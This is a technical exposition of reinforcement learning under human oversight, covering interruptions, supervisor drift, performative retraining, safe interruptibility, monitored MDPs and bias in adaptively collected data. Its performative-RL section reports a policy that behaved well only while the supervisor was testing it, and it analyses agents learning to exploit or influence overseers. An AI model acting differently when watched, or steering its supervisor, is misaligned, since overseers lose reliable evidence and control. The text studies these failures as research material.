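In the Q-OIL study, people supervising a simulated robot tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed, so they were not following a fixed rule based on the current state. Teegavarapu and colleagues drew this conclusion from 24 runs, one for each participant on each task, with about 200,000 transitions in total. They trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value function to measure how close the robot was to success. The robot's chosen action fell about as far short of the best available action when people took over as when they didn't.

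The corrections were often poor. By the reference values, human actions during interventions led to paths 3.16 times as long as the best one on average, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. In 83% of takeovers the robot made slower progress than an expert would have, and in 30% it ended up further from the goal. The human's action was still better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. Some people also followed a different plan, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right.

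Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model that predicts a takeover when recent progress falls below a threshold. It caught 61% of the takeovers in held-out data, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of the current action, but only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted happened. People's decisions to take over clearly depended on the past, but even the better model left most of their timing unexplained. The participants had all controlled robots remotely before, so novices might behave differently.

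As with other overrides, tabular Q-learning can still converge to Q∗ despite the dependence on the past and the poor corrections, provided the log records the executed actions. Poor corrections can improve coverage, because the agent sees the results of actions it would not have chosen.

If the log records the robot's proposed actions, the supervisor becomes part of the environment, and the Markov condition fails because the supervisor's interventions depend on the past. Suppose a robot at a locked door can push it, which never works, or go around, which ends the episode with a reward of 0.8. When the robot is about to push for the third time in a row, the supervisor takes over and unlocks the door with a key, which ends the episode with a reward of 1.

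Suppose first that the log records unlocking the door as a separate action that only the supervisor can take, and the target's maximum excludes that action. Pushing then always fails, but the robot can still go around afterwards, so with γ = 0.9 pushing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Going around immediately is worth 0.8, so the robot learns to do that.

If the log records the supervisor's success as the result of the third push, the robot's estimate depends on its current policy, and its data appear to confirm that policy. A robot that nearly always pushes gets a reward of 1 on about a third of its pushes. Its estimate Q for pushing approaches the solution of Q = 1/3 + (2/3) × 0.9 × Q, which is about 0.83, so it keeps pushing. A robot that nearly always goes around rarely pushes three times in a row, so its estimate stays near 0.72 and it keeps going around.

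Adding the number of failed pushes to the state restores the Markov condition. Pushing is then worth 0.81 at first, 0.9 after one failure and 1 after two. Q-learning converges to these values, and the robot learns to push until help arrives, which is probably not what the designers wanted. This repair also requires the designers to know which past events the supervisor reacts to, and the Q-OIL data suggest that this is hard to find out.

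### When rewards or dynamics drift

Rewards drift when a supervisor's standards change, and transition probabilities drift when, for example, a robot's wheels wear down. The table then has to track a changing Q∗.

Suppose an action's average reward rises by 0.001 per trial, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5. With steps of 1/n, the estimate is the average of all past rewards, so after 1,000 trials it lags the current average by about 0.5, and the lag keeps growing. A constant step of 0.1 reduces the lag to about 0.01, but random variation causes a typical error of about 0.11. A step of 0.01 reduces the random error to about 0.035 but increases the lag to about 0.1.

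The random error is roughly proportional to √α and the lag to v/α, where α is the step size and v is the drift per trial. The two balance when α is proportional to v^(2/3), which leaves an error proportional to v^(1/3). Even a well-chosen step size therefore leaves some error as long as the drift continues.

The table's error stays limited if the average rewards stay within a fixed range of the intended ones. Suppose each average reward is off by at most x, and the table's largest error is e. The targets are then off by at most x + γe on average, so in the long run the error falls to x/(1 − γ) or less. With x = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, that limit is 0.5. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (Shen and Jaillet, 2026) proves a bound of this form for an agent that sets hotel prices. Guests may change or cancel a booking up to 14 days later, so the agent uses a fixed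 model of their choices to fill in the missing part of each reward. More data removes the sampling noise but not the error from this model.

In simulations, this model significantly improved revenue in five of ten scenarios in which guests' behaviour shifted in ways it could represent. It lowered revenue by 1.4–2.6% when guests behaved in ways it could not represent. A designer who uses a model of a supervisor to fill in verdicts that arrive late would face the same risk.

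Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, measured drift with a variation budget. For rewards, this is

B_r = Σ max |r_{t+1}(s, a) − r_t(s, a)|

where r_t(s, a) is the average reward at step t, the maximum runs over all state-action pairs, and the sum runs over the T steps of the task. A second budget, B_p, adds up changes in the transition probabilities in the same way, and B is the total of the two. A supervisor who once cuts the reward for a box from 1 to 0.5 uses 0.5 of the budget, however long the task lasts. One who switches between the two rewards after every step uses another 0.5 each time.

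They measured performance by dynamic regret, which compares the agent's expected reward at each step with the best long-run average reward that would be possible if the current environment lasted forever. This benchmark changes with the environment, whereas ordinary regret often uses a single fixed policy as its benchmark.

Cheung and colleagues' algorithm keeps its dynamic regret below the order of

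D B^(1/4) S^(2/3) A^(1/2) T^(3/4)

ignoring logarithms, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. D is the diameter, the expected time the fastest policy needs to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. D must stay finite throughout, which rules out traps and any region that an overseer has completely closed off. A second version of the algorithm achieves the same bound without knowing the budget in advance.

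For the same setting, *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) proves that every algorithm has a dynamic regret of at least order D^(2/3) B^(1/3) S^(1/3) A^(1/3) T^(2/3) in some environment. In 2021, Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo closed the gap between T^(3/4) and T^(2/3) in most settings with a method that doesn't need to know the budget B. Ignoring the factors other than B and T, a budget of 1 over a million steps gives a worst-case loss per step of about 0.01 under the lower bound and 0.03 under Cheung and colleagues' upper bound. If the budget grows in proportion to T, as when a supervisor keeps changing standards at the same rate, neither per-step bound shrinks as the task gets longer.

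*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) gives a short argument for the T^(2/3) rate in a simpler setting without states. Suppose the best option changes every H steps and beats the others by only about 1/√H. Identifying the best option takes about H trials, and by then it has changed. The learner therefore loses about H × 1/√H = √H in each block of H steps. With H = 10,000, a million steps contain 100 blocks, and the learner loses about 100 in each, or 0.01 per step. Each change uses about 0.01 of the budget, for a total of about 1.

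Learning algorithms usually deal with drift by forgetting old data. Cheung and colleagues' algorithm estimates rewards and transition probabilities from a sliding window of recent steps, then plans for the most favourable environment consistent with those estimates. They found that using a window can cause planning errors that don't arise in tasks with one state. Suppose a room has two doors and exactly one is open at any time, but the agent has tried each door only while it was closed. The recent data would then suggest that there is no way out. To avoid this, the algorithm widens the range of transition probabilities it considers possible.

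Forgetting old data gives the agent no information about options it has stopped trying. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) studies tasks with one state and shows that accurate rewards reduce the loss from estimating each option, but the agent must still recheck options that may have improved unobserved. In some noise-free tasks, a method that doesn't know how much change to expect must also lose an amount that grows at least as fast as the fourth root of T/A, compared with methods tuned to the right change budget. Blocked actions need rechecking too, so someone has to test a blocked staircase from time to time in case a repair has made it safe.

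### When the overseer responds to the agent

Cheung and colleagues assume that the environment changes independently of the agent's policy, but supervisors often respond to what the agent does. Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges high interest to applicants it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the idea to MDPs in which the rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy in use.

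Designers commonly handle such changes by retraining repeatedly. They deploy a policy, let the environment respond, find the best policy for the changed environment, and deploy that one next. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best one for the environment it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

Whether retraining reaches a stable policy depends on how strongly the environment responds. Suppose a supervisor wants a robot to move at 1 metre per second and sets each week's reward to compensate for the previous week's speed. If the robot moved at speed x last week, this week's reward is highest at 1 − k(x − 1), where k measures how strongly the supervisor compensates, and retraining moves the robot to that speed. A speed of 1 is stable for every positive k, because retraining leaves it unchanged. The table shows what happens when the robot starts at 1.2.

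| Week | Weak response (k = 0.5) | Equal response (k = 1) | Strong response (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 2.01 |

Each week, retraining multiplies the speed's distance from 1 by k and reverses its direction. The speed settles if k is below 1 and alternates forever if k is exactly 1. If k is above 1, the swings grow until the robot reaches its physical limits. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining a predictive model converges if the sensitivity of the data to the model, multiplied by a number that depends on the shape of the loss function, is below 1. They showed that it can fail if the product is 1 or more. If the response jumps at some threshold, there may be no stable point, just as Empirical Sarsa had no fixed point when its overseer reacted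 only to complete certainty.

Smaller adjustments can stop the swings. With k = 1.5, a robot that moves only halfway to its new target each week goes from 1.2 to 0.95 and then to 1.01. They don't help when a supervisor gets used to high speeds and asks for more. If the target is 1 + 1.5(x − 1), the robot moves away from 1 even when it adjusts only halfway, though more slowly than with full adjustments.

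Regularization, which adds a penalty for departing from some reference behaviour, can stop both kinds of divergence. If the robot weights the rising target and a reference speed of 0.9 metres per second equally, it moves to their average each week and eventually settles at 0.8. This is below both the reference speed and the 1 metre per second that the supervisor originally wanted.

Mandal and colleagues' theorem uses regularization in a similar way. Their penalty grows with the square of the discounted time that the policy spends on each state-action pair, which favours spreading behaviour evenly. Repeated retraining converges to a stable policy for the regularized objective if the strength of the penalty, λ, exceeds

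12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

where ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly the rewards and transition probabilities respond to the policy. (This λ is unrelated to the exploration probability above.)

The required λ can be very large. With ten states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and no change in the transition probabilities, λ must exceed about 76,000. If there are two actions per state and each reward is at most 1, the penalty is then at least 190,000 for any policy, while the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would determine the policy almost entirely.

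Mandal and colleagues' experiments needed far less regularization. In their task, a learner steers a shared vehicle across a grid, and a group of other agents can override its direction by majority vote. Each agent sees a slightly different version of the grid and receives a small penalty for intervening. The agents adjust their overrides whenever the learner changes its policy, and a parameter β controls how sharply they respond. With λ = 1, retraining settled when the response was smooth but not when β = 200. With β = 10, it settled only when λ was large enough.

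Later work extended these results. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) covers environments that take several rounds to respond to a new policy, such as a supervisor whose trust changes slowly, and finds that retraining still converges with a similar amount of regularization. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, Mandal and Radanović (2024) prove convergence for a standard model of tasks with too many states to list in a table.

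When the learner has to estimate the changed environment from samples, both the original theorem and this extension need a coverage condition. The policy in use generates the data, so it must cover the behaviour that would be best once the environment has changed. If an overseer responds by permitting an action that the current policy never takes, the data contain no examples of that action.

A stable policy may not be the best one. Mandal and colleagues showed this using a task with one state and two actions, a and b. If the agent takes action a with probability θ, action a earns 0.5 − εθ and action b earns 0.5 + εθ, where 0 < ε < 0.25. For example, action a could be asking the supervisor for a check, and action b could be working alone. As the agent asks more often, the supervisor trusts its other work more but values each request less.

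An agent that never asks earns 0.5 per step. Both actions then earn the same, so it has no reason to change, and its policy is stable. The best policy is to ask a quarter of the time, which earns 0.5 + ε/8 on average, or 0.525 if ε = 0.2. But this policy is not stable. Not asking (b) now earns 0.55 and asking (a) only 0.45, so retraining makes the agent stop asking, and the extra reward disappears. Mandal and colleagues proved that the loss from using a stable policy instead of the best one goes to zero as the environment's response becomes weaker.

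Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, found the first method guaranteed to reach the best policy in polynomial time. It compares slightly different policies, each in the environment that it produces, and moves towards those that earn more. The guarantee requires the environment to respond smoothly to policy changes, every policy to keep visiting every state, and regularization to outweigh the environment's response. The policy it reaches is the best one for the regularized objective. With a human overseer, each comparison would also require exposing that person to another policy and waiting for a response.

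Designers may not want an agent to find this policy. An agent that accounts for how the supervisor responds has a reason to influence the supervisor. In Simulation-Oversight, for example, evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well only when the supervisor was testing it. In the two-action task, the best policy asks for checks because asking makes the supervisor more generous, even though checks earn less reward than working alone. An agent retrained against the supervisor's latest rewards ignores this effect, so it earns less reward but has no such reason to influence the supervisor.

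## When episodes are deleted or rewards go unseen

Instead of the methods above, a designer who wants an agent to ignore its overseer might simply delete every episode in which the overseer stepped in and train on the rest. This skews the data, because the remaining episodes are mostly those in which the overseer had no reason to step in.

### How deletion can lead to more interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong's warning about deletion rests on a small example. An agent starts in state s0 and chooses between two actions. Action b leads to a state where the next step always earns 1/2. Action a leads to state s1, where the next step is a matter of chance. Half the time it takes the agent to s3 and earns nothing, and half the time it takes the agent to s4 and earns 2/3. The reward arrives one step after the choice, so γ discounts it once:

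Q(s0, b) = γ × 1/2 = γ/2

Q(s0, a) = γ × (1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2/3) = γ/3

With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.45 for b and 0.30 for a, so the agent should choose b. Suppose an overseer interrupts whenever the agent enters s3, and an engineer deletes those episodes. In the remaining data, s1 always leads to s4, so the estimate for a rises to 2γ/3, or 0.60. The agent therefore switches to a, which leads to an interruption half the time, whereas b never does.

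More data do not help, because every episode with a that the engineer keeps earned 2/3, whether 500 of them remain or 500,000. In general, if the engineer keeps a transition to s′ with probability k(s′), the learner's data follow the probabilities

P_kept(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) k(s′) / Σ P(y | s, a) k(y)

where the sum runs over all next states y. These match the real probabilities only if k is the same for every next state that can occur.

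Full coverage does not remove the bias either. If the overseer interrupts only a share q of the visits to s3, some episodes through s3 stay in the data, and the estimate for a becomes 2γ/(3(2 − q)). The agent still prefers a when q is above 2/3.

The error comes from deleting the steps before the interruption. The move from s1 to s3 happened, and Q-learning can use it whatever the overseer did next. If an engineer removes only the steps the overseer controlled, the transition probabilities from s1 stay correct. The remaining risk is poor coverage of s3.

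### Reweighting episodes instead of deleting them

Monte Carlo methods learn from the total reward of complete episodes, so they cannot use the first half of an episode in this way. They can instead keep every episode and weight it. Each action multiplies the episode's weight by the action's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy, which includes the overseer. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05, the action multiplies the weight by ten.

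This corrects the bias if the behaviour policy is fixed and covers the target policy. Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* shows that the correction can fail if interruptions become more frequent over time, even when every possible episode occurs infinitely often. In the counterexample, the agent reaches a state with two actions, one with reward −1 and the other with reward −3. The target policy chooses each with equal probability, so the true value is −2. In episode n, the overseer forces the action with reward −3 unless the interruption fails, which happens with probability 1/(n log n).

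The higher-reward action then appears fewer than twice, on average, in the first million episodes. When it appears in episode n, that episode has a weight of n log n. If it first appears in episode 1,000, the weight is about 6,900, while the other 999 episodes have a combined weight of about 500. The weighted average jumps to about −1.1, then drifts back towards −3 until the action appears again, so it never settles at −2.

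Armstrong also proved that the method converges if the chance of following the agent's own policy in each state stays above a fixed minimum, or shrinks no faster than 1/log n. The proof assumes that the target policy can reach every state-action pair and that the overseer decides independently in each state. Suppose instead that an episode has two steps, each earning 1 if uninterrupted, and the overseer always interrupts exactly one. The agent's own policy would earn 2, but no logged episode does, so no weighting of complete episodes can recover that value. Q-learning can, because it combines steps from different episodes.

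### Pruning when several agents learn together

Deleting data can be the right fix when several agents learn side by side. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is too close, for fear of a collision. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns from Adam's interruptions to follow too closely, even though Bob never interrupts it himself. Adam can then no longer brake when there is snow on the road.

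Whether agents need protection from one another's interruptions depends on what their Q-tables contain. A joint-action learner has an entry for every combination of the agents' actions. An interruption changes which combination occurs but not what follows from it, so Q-learning doesn't require deleting interrupted data, just as with a single agent. An independent learner has entries only for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of its environment, so their interruptions affect its estimates.

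In the paper's example game, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and each earns 1 if the choices match. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 0 and plays it 95% of the time. The first agent then earns 0.95 on average for playing 0. If an overseer forces the second agent to play 1 on 90% of steps, playing 0 earns the first agent an average of only 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095.

El Mhamdi and colleagues' remedy, which they call pruning, is to send every agent a signal after each step on which anyone was interrupted. All the agents then leave that step out of their learning. In the game, the remaining steps again earn 0.95 on average. Pruning leaves the transition probabilities as they would be without interruptions because of the following condition, where x is the state, a the joint action, y the next state and r the reward:

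P(interruption | x, a, y, r) = P(interruption | x, a)

Given the state and the joint action, the outcome must be independent of whether an interruption occurred. This holds if the overseer decides whether to interrupt before seeing the outcome. It fails when an engineer deletes the move from s1 because it led to s3, a kind of deletion that El Mhamdi and colleagues warn against.

"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" proves that, when interrupted steps are deleted, independent learners keep exploring even as interruption becomes almost certain, and that interruptions do not affect what an agent learns from any given step. It does not prove that the agents reach the best joint policy. Independent learners often do so in practice, but no theorem guarantees it, even without an overseer. Interruptions can still influence which of several stable patterns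 the agents settle into, because they change how often each value estimate is updated. Deleting steps can also discard most of the data. If an overseer independently interrupts each of five agents on half of all steps, only about 3% of steps remain, because a step is kept only when no agent is interrupted.

### Rewards that exist but are not shown

A log can contain every step but lack some rewards. A home robot might get feedback only while its owner is in the room, although watering a dry plant is equally useful when the owner is out. A monitored MDP describes such tasks by adding a monitor to the environment. The monitor has its own states, such as on and off, and may have its own actions, such as asking to be watched. It determines whether the agent sees each reward and can impose a penalty for showing it. The agent's objective includes all rewards, seen or unseen, and any penalties.

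In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) compared three ways of handling unseen rewards. Their simulated robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and could give up 0.2 per step to see its rewards. A robot that counted unseen rewards as zero learned to view its rewards all the time, because watering appeared to earn a net 0.8 when the reward was seen and nothing otherwise. A robot that ignored steps with unseen rewards learned to view its rewards whenever it watered a plant. A robot that estimated each reward from the rewards it had seen, and used that estimate on every step, soon stopped viewing its rewards and performed almost optimally.

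When the estimated rewards are stored in a table, this third method converges to an optimal policy under four conditions:

- The environment has a finite or countable number of states and actions.
- With unlimited exploration, the agent visits every combination of environment state and monitor state infinitely often.
- For every state-action pair in the environment, the agent has some nonzero chance of seeing the reward.
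- The monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or nothing.

If rewards are random, these conditions don't guarantee convergence to the right values. A supervisor who records only the successful deliveries is truthful and shows the agent some rewards for delivering, but their average is too high, as it was when the engineer deleted the trips with dropped boxes. The pruning condition must therefore also hold for rewards, meaning that for a given state and action, the chance of seeing a reward must not depend on its size.

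### Why optimism fails when information has a price

The third condition makes it possible to see every reward, but the agent must still take the actions that reveal them. Many exploration methods optimistically give untried actions high estimates, so the agent tries them and corrects the estimates that were too high. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails in a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts next to the small coin and sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty.

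Suppose the agent starts with an estimate of 10 for each coin, the left coin is one move away, the right coin is four moves away, and γ = 0.9. Going left then appears to be worth 10 and going right about 7.3. Pushing the button first only lowers these figures. The agent goes left but does not see the reward, so it keeps its estimate and goes left again in every later episode. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can learn this only by pushing the button at least once, and its optimistic estimates make that look like a mistake. Picking a hypothesis at random, as Kosoy's agent does, has the same weakness if pushing the button is a bad move under every hypothesis.

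Parisi and colleagues therefore separated exploration from estimated value. At each step t, their agent finds the state-action pair it has tried least often, counting the monitor's states and actions too. If log t divided by the number of tries exceeds a threshold, the agent heads for that pair. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1, an agent at its millionth step explores only if it has tried some pair fewer than 14 times, and at its billionth step only if it has tried some pair fewer than 21 times. The agent thus tries every pair infinitely often, including those that involve the button, but spends a shrinking share of its time exploring. They proved that it converges to an optimal policy. But because it tries everything, it is unsuitable for environments with traps.

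### When some rewards can never be seen

If the monitor never shows a particular reward, exploration cannot reveal it, and the agent may be unable to tell which policy is best. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) aimed instead for a minimax-optimal policy. This is the best policy for the worst task that fits the rewards the agent can see. In that task, every reward the agent can never see takes the lowest possible value. If the agent can see every reward, only one task fits, and the minimax-optimal policy is optimal for it.

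In their illustration, one path leads to gold bars and another to a snake. A third leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The minimax-optimal choice is the gold, even if the third path in fact leads to the treasure.

If the agent were pessimistic from the start, it would not look for rewards that it could see with some effort. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, the agent seeks out state-action pairs whose reward it has not yet seen. Its incentive to retry a pair depends on the highest plausible chance of seeing the reward, which after N failed attempts is 1 − e^(−c/N), where c sets the level of confidence. With c = 3, this is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100. In "optimize" episodes, the agent assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen and follows the best policy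 under that assumption. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

Kazemipour and colleagues proved the first finite-time bound for monitored MDPs. With high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of minimax-optimal on all but a limited number of steps. The bound on that number grows in proportion to 1/(ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ), among other factors, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If a supervisor goes from showing every reward to showing only 5% of them, the bound becomes 20 times larger. They also showed that, in a simpler setting without states, the dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable.

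The new algorithm did significantly better than the earlier one by Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about equally well on the other five. In a separate grid task, some cells had a hidden reward of −10. The new algorithm learned to avoid them, while the earlier one kept visiting them because nothing ever corrected its random initial guesses. Starting the earlier algorithm with low guesses would fix this in the long run. The new algorithm's pessimism about hidden rewards happened to be correct in this task because −10 was the lowest possible reward. It would also have avoided those cells if their hidden reward had been high.

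A neural network can guess unseen rewards from similar cases, which a table cannot do. In another experiment, first released in 2025, Mohammedalamen and Bowling showed their plant-watering robot its rewards only in the left half of a room. It learned to water plants properly in both halves, and its reward predictions were about as accurate in the right half as in the left. The robot succeeded because both halves followed the same rule, but the data were equally consistent with a task in which plants on the right should be left dry.

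In a follow-up experiment, only the right half contained cacti, and watering one carried a penalty of 1. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants in that half, although the two looked different. It never saw the penalties that would have corrected this behavior.

To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions tend to be similar for familiar objects and to differ for strange ones. To train the most cautious policy, they repeatedly drew ten models and improved the policy against the one under which it scored lowest. In a test with unfamiliar kinds of plant in the unwatched half, a robot using a single reward model watered one new kind about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the watched half. The cautious policy watered the new kind about 80%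 less, while watering ordinary plants slightly more than before. This method makes harmful guesses less likely but can't guarantee their absence, because all the models can be wrong in the same way.

### Outcomes recorded only for approved cases

In a monitored MDP, a reward occurs even when the agent can't see it, but a proposal that an overseer rejects has no outcome. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans, and a supervisor who rejects a delivery never learns how it would have gone. This is the selective-labels problem.

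Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 deliveries. The supervisor approves 600, and 540 of those succeed, a success rate of 90%. The rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 54%, if every rejected delivery would have failed, to 94%, if every one would have succeeded. Another million proposals handled in the same way would not narrow this range.

An assumption about the supervisor can narrow the estimate of the overall success rate. Suppose half of the proposals are for light parcels and half for heavy ones. The supervisor approves 400 light parcels, and 380 succeed (95%). The supervisor also approves 200 heavy parcels, and 160 succeed (80%). If only weight influences the supervisor's decisions, the approved parcels of each kind are representative of the rejected ones. The success rate if every proposal were approved would then be about 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%.

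But the supervisor may also have considered damage to the boxes, which the log does not record. The rejected parcels would then be worse than approved ones of the same weight, and 87.5% would be too high. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) shows that logged data alone cannot determine expected rewards when hidden information affects both actions and outcomes. Other recorded variables that reflect the hidden information can make up for this, but only under further conditions.

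Approving some rejected deliveries at random removes the need for such assumptions. Suppose the supervisor lets through 20 of the 400 rejected deliveries, chosen at random, and 10 succeed. If weight were all that mattered, about 17 would have succeeded. The supervisor must therefore have known something that isn't in the log, and the overall success rate is probably nearer 74%, give or take about 9 percentage points. Unlike the range from 54% to 94%, this margin shrinks as more data come in.

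| How the supervisor decides | What the records can establish | What they cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| By recorded features, sometimes approving every kind of case | Success rate for every kind of case | Nothing further about average success rates |
| By recorded features, always rejecting some kinds | Success rate for the other kinds | Success rate for the kinds always rejected |
| Partly by unrecorded information | Success rate among approved cases, and a range for all cases | Whether a more lenient rule would do better |
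| As in any row above, but approving a random share of rejections | Success rate for all cases | Nothing further about average success rates |

In all four situations, the records also show how a stricter rule would have performed, if that rule uses recorded features to choose among cases the supervisor already approves.

The problem becomes self-reinforcing when the learner itself decides what to approve. Theorists call this one-sided feedback, or "apple tasting", after a seller who can find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. The learner gets evidence of its mistaken approvals but not of its mistaken rejections.

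Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and a rejection 0, and a learner keeps approving a type of job until its failures outnumber its successes. A type that succeeds 60% of the time is worth approving, but there is a two in three chance (0.4/0.6) that its failures will at some point outnumber its successes, and the learner then rejects it forever. A type that succeeds 40% of the time is certain to be rejected eventually. In the long run, the learner's only mistakes are therefore rejections of good jobs.

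Although optimism failed with the coins, it helps here because approving an uncertain job reveals its value. A learner that assumes rarely tried jobs are valuable will return to a good one after an unlucky start. A pessimistic learner, like the pessimistic shield, will keep rejecting every type of job that the supervisor has always rejected.

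## Biased estimates from adaptive sampling and from what the overseer knows

A learner that rejects a good type of job after an unlucky start keeps a misleading record of it, even if nobody deletes or hides any results. The early results distort the average because they also determine how much data follows. An overseer who suspends an action after a bad result causes the same problem.

### How a stopping rule biases an average

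Suppose an action succeeds half the time. An overseer allows at most two tries and suspends the action after its first failure. Three records are possible.

| Record | Probability | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1/2 | 0 |
| Success, then failure | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Two successes | 1/4 | 1 |

The expected success rate in the record is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, although every try had a 50% chance of success. The expected rate is lower because a first success is averaged with the result of a second try, while a first failure is the whole record.

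*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) gives a general formula for bandit problems, which are tasks with one state where the agent repeatedly chooses among several actions:

bias = −Cov(average, number of tries) / expected number of tries

The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly the two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of tries is 1.5, so the bias is −0.1875/1.5 = −0.125.

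Pooling the raw results avoids this bias. If 1,000 robots each follow the same rule, their expected totals are 750 successes in 1,500 tries, or half. An engineer who instead averages the robots' individual success rates gets about 0.375. A single robot has only its own record, so it cannot correct the bias this way.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that every action's average result at any fixed time is too low in expectation if the rule for choosing actions meets two conditions. First, if the rule picks an action, it would still pick it if that action's average were higher and all else were equal. Second, when the rule passes over an action, that action's results do not affect which other action it picks. The only exception is an action whose number of tries does not depend on its own results. The ε-greedy rule meets both conditions.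 The bias arises because a lucky start leads to more tries, which pull the average back towards the truth, while an unlucky start leads to fewer, so the average tends to stay low.

The bias can rank a worse action above a better one. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, an agent tries two actions once each, then repeats the one that did better, or the first if they tie. If the true success rates are 0.90 and 0.89, their formulas give expected sample averages of about 0.860 and 0.885.

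Shin and colleagues showed that decisions about when to stop and which action to report can push averages up. Suppose a supervisor tests an action with a 50% success rate until it first succeeds, then certifies it. The recorded success rate will be 69% on average. If the supervisor instead tries two such actions once each and reports the better result, the reported rate will be 75% on average. The lil'UCB algorithm uses its results to choose what to try, when to stop and which action to report, and Shin and colleagues proved that the average for the action it reports is always biased upward.

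An overseer's records can therefore overstate the success rates of some actions and understate those of others. In the two-try example, actions that succeed on the first try have an average observed success rate of 0.75, while suspended ones have a rate of 0. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (2026) describes the same pattern in clinical trials, including those that researchers stop for safety reasons. If a trial had no firm stopping rule, nobody can know how large its bias is.

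### When the bias disappears

Allowing more tries increases the bias in the two-try example if the overseer still suspends the action after its first failure. With a limit of three tries, the expected recorded success rate is 0.333. With no limit, it is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307, because every action eventually fails and its record always ends with that failure.

The average does converge to the true value if the number of tries is certain to grow without limit, as *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) explains. Growth in the expected number of tries is not enough. Suppose an overseer permanently drops an action if its first result is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the true mean. With normally distributed results, this happens in 5% of runs. The expected number of tries still grows without limit because of the other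 95%, but in the 5% the estimate stays at that first result.

Suspension makes the error permanent because it stops the endless updates that the classical Q-learning theorems require.

When tries do continue, the bias can shrink very slowly. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, studied UCB1, which picks the action with the highest value of

average + √(2 log t / n)

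where t is the current step and n is the number of tries so far. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. If two actions are equally good and their rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the bias of each average is roughly 0.5/√(2 log T) standard errors after T steps. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average. The bias is about 0.095 standard errors after a million steps and still about 0.067 after a trillion.

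A larger bonus makes the choice of action less sensitive to luck and so reduces the bias, but it also makes the agent take inferior actions more often. Under the rules that Wang and colleagues studied, halving the bias in this way roughly quadruples the regret.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of an average. With enough independent data, about 95% of such intervals contain the true value. The intervals can remain unreliable when the data are collected adaptively, even though the averages converge.

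Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, illustrated the problem with two equally good actions. An experimenter splits the first half of the tries evenly, then gives 90% of the second half to the action with the higher average. Suppose there are 1,000 tries and rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The action that started better gets about 700 tries, and its estimated mean is about 0.013 too high on average. The other gets about 300, and its estimate is about 0.030 too low. With 100,000 tries, both biases are a tenth as large, but so are the standard errors, so the biases are just as large relative to the confidence interval.

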